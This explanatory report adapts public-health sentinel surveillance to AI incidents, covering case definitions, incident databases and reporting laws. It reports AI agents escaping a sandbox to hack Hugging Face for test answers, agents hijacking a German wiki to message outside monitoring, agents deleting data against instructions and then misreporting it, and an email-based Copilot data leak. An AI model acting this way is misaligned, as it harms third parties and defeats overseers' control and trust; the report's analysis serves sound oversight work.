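# Designing sentinel surveillance for AI incidents when most deployments go unmonitored

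## What sentinel surveillance is and why AI incidents call for it

Sentinel surveillance means tracking harmful events by closely monitoring a small, chosen set of sites and inferring from them what is happening in a population too large to monitor in full. Public health agencies have long used it, mostly for infectious disease. Its use for AI is recent, and most work so far consists of proposals and pilots.

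The first reason to try sentinel surveillance is the scale of AI use. OpenAI reports more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses in *The work now within reach*. In August 2025, people were already sending ChatGPT more than three billion messages a day, according to Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users over 4x from last year*. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or use caused harm. Nobody knows how many occur, because most AI use goes unobserved. If, for illustration, one message in a million led to harm, ChatGPT alone would produce more than 3,000 incidents a day. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, held 1,200 in total in October 2025, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

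### Four ways of looking for cases

In passive surveillance, an authority waits for others to send in reports, as when doctors notify the health department of hepatitis diagnoses. This is cheap and gives wide coverage, but the authority has little control over the quality or timing of the reports. AI incident databases mostly work this way, relying on news stories and voluntary submissions. They therefore hold only events visible enough for somebody to report, a limit that *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) also notes.

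Active surveillance means looking for cases on a set plan. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes how Vermont combined it with passive surveillance. The state already received unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases, and a health department employee also called a random sample of medical practices every week to ask for cases. In Kentucky in 1983, staff who solicited reports of hepatitis A found nine cases that the passive system would have missed, at a cost of about $4,300 in wages and telephone bills. CDC also cites one comparison in which active surveillance found more cases but did not find them sooner.

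*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) defines sentinel surveillance as an arrangement in which a preselected sample of sources agrees to report all cases of defined conditions, and analysts infer the wider trend from that sample. In US flu reporting, for example, about 4,000 outpatient providers report each week how many patients came in with a fever plus a cough or sore throat, and how many came in for any reason, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. Analysts need both counts to calculate the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness. The textbook chapter *Surveillance* gives the usual reason for choosing this design, which is that passive reports are not good enough and there is no money to search for cases everywhere.

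Syndromic surveillance means watching for early, indirect signs of a problem before anyone has confirmed a case. About 83 percent of US emergency departments send visit data to a national system, often within 24 hours, so a wave of respiratory illness can show up before laboratory results do. This faster data is less precise, so a count of diarrhea cases can hold steady while cholera rises if a more common infection is falling at the same time.

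The categories overlap. The flu network counts symptoms and not confirmed infections, so it is syndromic as well as sentinel.

For AI, a sentinel site is a deployment, an organisation or a panel of users that someone monitors closely to learn about a larger population. It could be a hospital's note-taking assistant, or a few thousand volunteers who let researchers search their transcripts (the stored records of individual conversations or agent runs). The site agrees to a case definition, which is a written rule for whether an event counts as a case, and opens its records to reviewers on a fixed schedule, even in months when nothing seems wrong.

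### Who can see what

How much anyone can observe depends on how a model reaches its user. The two most important parties are the provider, which develops a model or offers access to it, and the deployer, which puts an AI system to use.

Consumer chat is the kind of use most visible to the provider, because conversations pass through its servers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes automated classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower checks that follow up on anything suspicious, and other monitors that review aggregated logs later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) illustrates what a provider can do with this access. For one analysis, the company took a 0.1 percent sample of recent users and had a classifier sort their messages into 53 categories. The choice of data reflects the purpose, which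 was to measure adoption. The data cover only individual plans, and the sample leaves out users under 18 and users whom OpenAI had banned, two groups that anyone studying harm would particularly want to include.

Even full access to consumer chats can reveal that a model gave someone bad medical advice but seldom whether the person followed it. Sidhu and colleagues note that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, come to light only when the people affected report them. They also cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which should be easier to detect automatically than an injury in someone's home.

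Incidents are harder to see with business access, where a company builds a product on a provider's model. The provider may see the text going in and out but not who the end user is or what the product did with the answer. Some contracts also limit how long the provider may keep that text, or forbid keeping it at all. The deployer knows more about the setting if it keeps logs, but may know little about the model. Sidhu and colleagues find that signs of harm are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that no single actor can see them all.

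When a firm runs a model on its own machines, the provider can't see how it is used. Transcripts exist only if the firm stores them, and outsiders see them only if the firm agrees. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are even harder to monitor. A person can run one on a home computer with no network connection, and the publisher may know roughly how many people downloaded the model but nothing about how they use it.

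The law does not currently fill this gap. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide lay outside any incident reporting framework.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose the reports were better than they are. They would still not show, by themselves, whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both make the point that a raw count mixes three things, which multiply together:

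reports = amount of use × harm per use × chance that an incident gets reported

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is epidemiologists' term for the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. The figures below are invented and cover one type of incident over two years.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
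| Incidents per million conversations | 100 | 50 |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that someone reported | 2% | 4% |
| Reports received | 20 | 40 |

Reports doubled, even though the number of incidents did not change and the risk in any one conversation fell by half. Dividing the reports by the amount of use corrects only part of the error, because it gives two reports per million conversations in both years when the true rate halved. People had become more willing to report incidents, perhaps after a prominent news story, and this hid the improvement.

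Suppose a tenth of all conversations take place at sentinel sites, where reviewers catch half of the incidents. They find 50 incidents among 1 million conversations in the first year and 50 among 2 million in the second, so the measured rate falls from 50 per million to 25. Both figures are half the true rate, but they correctly show that it fell by half. This holds only if the sites resemble the rest of the population and the reviewers keep catching the same share of incidents. According to CDC, a system that misses many cases can still be useful for following trends, as long as the share it catches stays reasonably constant.

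Real counts can be much messier than this. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, which they counted as two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. The rest were safety tests and composite entries, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A jump of that size mostly reflects what kind of information reached the database, and it doesn't show whether chatbots became more dangerous.

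### The basic measures

Five measures describe how well a surveillance system performs, and the invented example is enough to show them all.

Coverage is the share of all relevant AI use that the system could observe, here 10 percent. CDC's network for tracking flu hospitalizations covers about the same share of the US population. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector or system catches. Here it is 50 percent at the sites but 5 percent across the whole population, because nine-tenths of the incidents happen elsewhere. A sensitivity figure therefore means little unless its author says which population it refers to.

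Specificity is the share of non-cases that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. The rarer the harm, the higher specificity must be to keep false flags from outnumbering real cases. If the detector at the sites has a specificity of 99.9 percent, it wrongly flags about 1,000 of the first year's million conversations, along with the 50 real cases it catches. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that are true cases, is then 50 out of 1,050, or just under 5 percent, so reviewers would read about twenty harmless transcripts for every harmful one. A specificity of 99.99 percent would cut the false flags to about 100 and raise the predictive value to a third.

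Reporting completeness is the share of true incidents that reach a given database or authority. In the example, it was 2 percent in the first year and 4 percent in the second. The sentinel sites catch only slightly more, 5 percent of all incidents, but the people running them know how many conversations they searched and can measure what share of cases they miss. Learning either for a stream of voluntary reports requires a separate study.

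Sentinel surveillance can easily miss rare events, as *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* warns in the case of newly emerging diseases. If a type of incident happens ten times a year across all use, and each has a 5 percent chance of turning up at the sites in the example, there is about a 60 percent chance that none will turn up there in a whole year. An empty record would then be only weak evidence that such incidents weren't happening. Abraham and colleagues apply the same caution in their own scheme, where the category for harms with no recorded incidents indicates only a lack of evidence. A legal duty to report is a better tool for detecting a single catastrophic event.

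### Where the comparison with disease holds and where it strains

Mengesha and colleagues argue that public health surveillance methods suit AI because AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure, and reporting is patchy. Written case definitions, the separation of exposure from harm, and corrections for reporting delay all carry over with little change. The 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database were reported after an average delay of 170 days.

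The statistical methods carry over less well to AI. Abraham and colleagues tried to use statistical models to infer the stage of an AI hazard from incident data corrected for delay, exposure and media attention. They judged the models inadequate on their own and recommend that expert panels determine the stage, with the models as an aid. Their test case, autonomous vehicles in California, was also unusually favorable, because the state requires companies testing the vehicles to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. Most AI uses have no comparable reporting requirements or usage records.

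Software updates are one way AI products differ from the diseases that sentinel systems track. A new flu strain takes time to spread and reaches regions at different times, while a provider can replace the model behind a million deployments in an afternoon. CDC sets its flu baseline, the level above which activity counts as raised, from the quiet weeks of the previous three seasons. Three years of history for an AI product would mostly describe models that are no longer in service, so a sentinel system has to record which version produced each transcript, and its operators have to expect updates to make the baseline invalid. But if an update causes harm everywhere at once, a handful of sites can show it, whereas an outbreak in one town may not reach any sentinel doctor in the country. Downloaded open-weight models are an exception, since each copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

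AI incidents also need not spread from one to another, as flu cases do. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose to two people, the only link between the incidents may be a flaw in the model. Methods for estimating transmission are therefore of little use here, and drug safety monitoring is a closer comparison than flu surveillance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses adverse event reporting for AI and mentions the US systems for vaccines and drugs as the usual examples. Some misuse does spread, as when people share a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, but a designer should look for evidence of that before assuming it.

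Concealment is harder to deal with. People with the flu usually have no reason to hide it from a doctor, but someone using a model to write scam messages has good reason to hide it, and can switch to an open-weight model at home on learning that a service is monitored. Recorded misuse at the sentinel sites would then fall even though the misuse continued. Public health agencies face a partly similar problem with behaviors such as heavy drinking and unprotected sex, which they track through repeated surveys, but fraudsters are unlikely to answer a survey honestly. A model might also conceal its behavior. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's frontier AI law makes it reportable when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

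## What incident databases and reporting laws catch and miss

A designer planning a sentinel system can already draw on public databases of AI incidents, which several organisations run, and on the reports of certain serious events that a few laws require companies to file with a government. These sources supply real cases but don't show how common harm is, and an event that counts in one often doesn't count in another.

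### How four databases collect their entries

The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event into one incident, so ten articles about one crash add one to the total. The total also includes near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), because the database's definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Abraham and colleagues counted 5,300 reports behind the 1,200 incidents it held in October 2025. By September 2026, incident numbers on the database's home page had reached 1,697, which is a rough guide to its size because some numbers may be unused.

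Incidents can enter the database years after they happen. The newest entries in September 2026 included the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for tracking his estranged wife with license-plate readers. A local television station had reported the arrest in October 2022. Another entry, a knife attack on children in Zürich in October 2024, was added after the indictment described how the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan it.

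The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each day's search starts with a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles and clusters those about the same event. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which is broader than a near miss. The models then classify each article separately, and the cluster gets the most common label. Another model writes the summary and fills in the country, the type of harm and other labels from three of the articles.

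To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, then uses a language model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, and OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A case that returns to the news at trial could therefore be counted twice. OECD's figures for the monitor's output range from about 10 to 30 incidents and hazards a day.

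AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository compiled by hand from public sources and submissions. It has the widest scope of the four because it accepts controversies as well as incidents, and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. Its definition of an incident includes events that potentially cause harm, but only if they have become public.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is narrower. It covers AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools instead of only producing text. The researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press stories and legal records. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs that shared an identifier, a source, a vendor and date, or a similar title, and one curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left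 487 records, which they froze in September 2026. Each record needs a working source and a word-for-word quotation establishing what happened, and the researchers excluded 52 leads without such support. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so it is unknown how often two independent reviewers would agree.

The registry records separately who acted, how the event came to light and whether anyone was harmed. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The registry classifies this as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies this only as a demonstration because no customer lost anything.

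### Using the entries without over-reading them

These collections are most useful for detail about individual cases. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database describes an Australian patient whose doctor used an AI note-taking assistant that added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. That example would help someone write a case definition for hospital note-takers. The Agent Incident Registry can also expose gaps in safety tests. It has 92 records of agents failing without an attacker, while all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test set for agents, begin with an attack.

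The OECD monitor and AIAAIC are broader, covering many industries and countries, so a designer can use them to find types of harm that a sentinel system would otherwise leave out. But the OECD monitor includes only what established news outlets report.

A database can also provide a lower bound on harm, but only after someone removes duplicates, near misses and entries that don't describe a particular event. Removing these would halve the number of 2025 entries on chatbots and self-harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, 184 of the 487 records involve realized harm.

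Kumar and colleagues show that the share of agent failure records involving harm, 38 percent overall, depends on where the records came from. It therefore doesn't measure how often agent failures cause harm. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in real use or failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If security researchers published more demonstrations, the share would fall even if agents became more dangerous. A few websites also have a large effect on the results. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24 percent involved harm, but this rises to 40 percent without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

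For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues don't estimate failure rates. They add that their duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and were not a random sample. This is a reason for caution about capture-recapture, which estimates a hidden total from the overlap between lists.

### Testing a database against compulsory reports

California requires companies to report driverless-car collisions within ten days or face penalties. These reports offer a rare chance to check an incident database against a much fuller record. Abraham and colleagues compared them with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They give the shared period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months, so the exact figures need some caution.

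The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The database's smaller count could still be useful if it rose and fell with the state's, but it barely did. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The database's count could therefore account for only about 1.5 percent (0.123 squared) of the monthly variation in collisions. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. Abraham and colleagues shifted the series by up to six months either way, and the highest correlation was 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

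They also asked whether the two records would lead an analyst to the same broad judgment. To test this, they used six phases adapted from how governments classified the state of an epidemic when case counts were unreliable.

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place |
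| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate stays high, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

Each phase suggests a different response, from early-warning monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. A type of harm can also return to an earlier phase, for example when a safeguard stops working.

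Abraham and colleagues applied the same classification rules to both records, and the phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, while the collision record had no months in that phase. But even in the remaining 39 months, only about a third of the phases matched, compared with about a fifth expected by chance.

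A statistical program found five lasting shifts in the collision reports, but only two of them also appeared in the database. The three missing shifts were in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues think these reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. California counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database series seems to include events outside the state and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so a poor match is less surprising. Still, anyone using the database to track the risk of driverless cars would run into the same problems.

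Incidents per mile could be calculated only for December 2020 to November 2024, when mileage data were available. Over that period the number of incidents stayed almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents are explained by more driving, not greater danger. The evidence that the rate actually declined is weak, because if the true rate had been steady, random variation would produce a trend at least this strong about 27 percent of the time (p = 0.274).

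### What expert readers could recover

Because the statistical rules did so badly, Abraham and colleagues tried reading the entries as an informed person would. They set aside the Tesla crashes, concentrated on California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents would mostly follow miles driven. Three events stood out. Waymo's first recorded incident, in February 2016, marked the arrival of driverless cars in the state. An incident in June 2022 showed Cruise expanding there, and another in October 2023 led to Cruise's withdrawal. The researchers say this sequence identified two of the most important shifts in the collision record.

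This is encouraging, but the test wasn't blind. Abraham and colleagues had themselves analysed the collision reports, and an independent panel that hadn't seen them might have picked out different events. They also acknowledge that the reading recovered changes in the number of cars on the road, not in the danger per mile.

They then studied deepfakes, which have no official count to check against. The AI Incident Database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for use, the researchers counted the stars (public bookmarks) that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

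Raw incident counts rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series had already jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The jump persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, such as how quickly old stars lose weight, so it is unlikely to result from one arbitrary setting. The finding could still be wrong, because stars measure programmers' interest rather than how many deepfakes people make, and every version of the analysis relied on the same news-based database that had tracked driverless cars poorly.

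The final label also depended on judgment. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes after March 2022 counted as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead because they saw no evidence that any intervention had lastingly reduced the risk. An expert panel would have to make many decisions like this one, and outsiders could judge its conclusions only if it published its reasons.

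### Who must report, and how fast

Unlike California's rules for driverless cars, the main AI reporting laws cover rare and severe events and don't collect matching data on how much the systems are used.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force; fines possible since August |
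| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Originally due from August 2026; check for postponement |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
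| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |

Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The article doesn't specify a number of days, but companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

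The start date of Article 73 is less certain. The law firm Hunton gave it as August 2026 when describing the European Commission's draft guidance, but the Commission later proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A designer should confirm the current date before counting on these reports.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The draft guidance on Article 73 narrows the rights criterion. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, companies would report only violations that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain areas. One person's unfair rejection would presumably not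 qualify. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press also object that the draft focuses on single failures by single agents. Harm that is minor in each case but repeated across thousands of deployments could go unreported under such a rule. Sentinel sites are well placed to find this kind of harm.

The three US state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set it out, there are four ways to qualify:

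- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

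Of the four descriptions, only deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A suicide after a chatbot encouraged self-harm would probably not fit any of the four, but it could count as a serious incident under the EU's wording, which includes a single death caused indirectly.

California's law does require companies to disclose some information before an incident occurs. Fortune (2026) reports that companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, says on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that large developers must also send it summaries of any assessment of such risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

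Outsiders will see little of this. A California incident report need only include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but in 2027 the state will begin publishing a report on the incidents it receives (CalMatters, 2025). A summary might confirm that a type of event has happened, but a surveillance team would need much more detail to match individual incidents to cases in a database or at a sentinel site.

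### How the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment whose only route to the open internet was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

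Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21.

The OECD monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) labels the event an AI incident, and an explanation written by a language model calls it a disruption of critical infrastructure. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, told Mission Local that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

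*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law may not have required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the provision on deception could apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat on its test, which might count as deceiving the company. But they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts didn't make clear whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was that the event show materially increased catastrophic risk.

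KQED gives a simpler reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording favors Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, because it excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior in question. OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking on a set task, not to see whether models would escape and attack a real company. Under either reading, the developer has to settle several difficult questions before it knows whether it must report.

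*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that, as of November 30, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the legal definition of a reportable incident. New York's and Illinois's laws use essentially the same definition, so they would not have changed the outcome. The paper also found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes.

### How the EU AI Office responded

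OpenAI notified the AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

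The breach may also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that it arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office still sent OpenAI a formal request for information, after finding the documents the company had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic received one too, after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October, without naming the recipients, that the office had sent requests about security, external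 evaluation and how model use is monitored.

Since August 2, the AI Office's powers have included obtaining access to models, requiring corrective measures and, in serious cases, asking a provider to withdraw a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office could use these powers to uncover details that a brief incident report omits, but it must first learn that an incident has occurred.

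OpenAI's other incidents show how uneven that flow of information is. The company filed a report with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not formally reported a security incident known as RubyGems when a Commission spokesperson spoke to the news outlet. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a count of formal reports would not have included it.

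Reporting to other governments has been slow as well. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the firms their agents had breached. It recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses.

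A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered the agents on the German wiki. By then, the agents had published roughly 18,000 posts over two months, and none of the monitoring in place had caught them.

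## Deciding what counts as a case and what to divide it by

A sentinel system calculates a rate by dividing cases by exposure, and reviewers can disagree about how to count both. If one hospital counts every wrong dose in an AI-drafted note and another counts only those that reached a patient, their rates will differ even if the software behaves the same way at both.

Epidemiologists prevent this with a case definition, which can include limits on time, place and person. CDC's *Lesson 1* describes a listeria outbreak in North Carolina in 2000. Investigators counted only Winston-Salem residents who fell ill between October 24 and January 4 and had the bacterium in a normally sterile part of the body.

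### Suspected, probable and confirmed

Many case definitions have tiers because some cases come with better evidence than others. Under the US measles definition of 1996, any fever with a rash was a suspected case. A probable case had the full set of symptoms but no useful laboratory result and no known link to a confirmed case. A case was confirmed if it had a positive test, or the full set of symptoms and such a link. Officials could reclassify or drop a case as results came in.

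The same tiers can be used for AI agents that delete files against instructions. In this illustration, which is not an existing standard, a case is one agent run that meets four conditions:

- The agent deleted at least one file that existed before the run.
- A written instruction from the user or deployer, in force at the time, prohibited the deletion.
- Nobody with authority over the file requested or approved the deletion.
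- Somebody lost data or had to spend time restoring it.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspected | A complaint, an automated alert or the agent's own message suggests such a deletion |
| Probable | The transcript contains the instruction and the deletion command but no approval, and the user reports a loss; nobody can check the files themselves |
| Confirmed | As for probable, and a comparison of the files before and after the run proves the deletion |
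| Not a case | Evidence rules out at least one of the four conditions |

The confirmed tier requires a check of the files because agents give unreliable accounts of what they did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. The *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) benchmark uses a more dependable test, comparing the files that existed before the run with those that remain after it. A reviewer still has to establish whether anyone asked for the missing files to be deleted.

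News reports need checking too. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared 253 reported agent incidents with the most detailed sources available. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and the sources contradicted two. One of those two was a headline claim that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. A sentinel team would have recorded that event as suspected and later removed it.

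The choice of tier depends on the purpose. CDC recommends a loose definition for rare and dangerous diseases, where a missed case can do serious harm, and a strict one for studying causes. A sentinel team could likewise investigate every suspected case but calculate its rate from probable and confirmed cases. If it used confirmed cases alone, the rate would rise as soon as a site began saving copies of its files, even if the agents behaved the same.

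### Getting two reviewers to agree

Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the second condition. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working context, typically when software compressed a long session. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that was told only to suggest deletions, lost that instruction in this way, and then deleted more than 200 emails. One reviewer might call this disobedience, and another might object that the agent no longer had the instruction. The definition has to settle this in advance, so here an instruction stays in force until the person who gave it withdraws it, whether or not the agent can still see it.

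Labelers also tend to agree more on plain facts than on causes. When Wang and colleagues had two language models label the incidents independently, Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for whether there was an attacker but 0.65 for whether the agent's own decision caused the harm. The definition above therefore uses what the agent deleted and what the instruction was, and leaves out whether the agent was "at fault".

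A pilot can reveal the remaining ambiguities in the case definition. Two reviewers from different sites separately classify the same 50 transcripts, rewrite the condition they disagreed on most, and repeat the process with new transcripts.

Case definitions also change. CDC published its first definition of SARS in March 2003 and revised it several times by June, as scientists learned what caused the disease. An AI team should record which version of the definition it applied to each case. After a revision, it can reclassify a sample of older cases to estimate how much of any jump in the count comes from the new wording.

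### Near misses and severity

If a permission check blocks a forbidden deletion, nobody loses anything and the event is a near miss. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near miss. The AI Incident Database keeps a separate category for dangers that haven't yet led to an event.

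A sentinel team should count near misses but report them separately. Suppose a site installs a better permission check, and 50 deletions a month become 50 blocked attempts. A combined total would stay at 50 and hide the improvement.

The boundary is still hard to draw, and Sidhu and colleagues list it among the field's open problems. A file that someone restores from a backup in two minutes is a borderline example. The definition above counts this as a case because somebody had to restore the file, but a severity scale should give it the lowest rating.

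Zhong and colleagues' categories could provide such a scale. Among reports where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 31 percent described damage that was easy to undo, 29 percent damage that took substantial effort to repair, 17 percent partial permanent loss, and 23 percent total loss. People are probably more likely to complain publicly about serious losses, so cases at a sentinel site should be milder overall. Sites should record severity separately from the tier, since a suspected case can involve a total loss.

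### One fault in a thousand deployments

If a faulty update makes agents delete files in a thousand deployments, these count as a thousand cases when calculating a rate, because each run could have gone right, even though the engineers have only one fault to fix. The simplest solution is to give every case its own ID and a second ID for the fault behind it, so that the team can report "1,000 cases from one fault".

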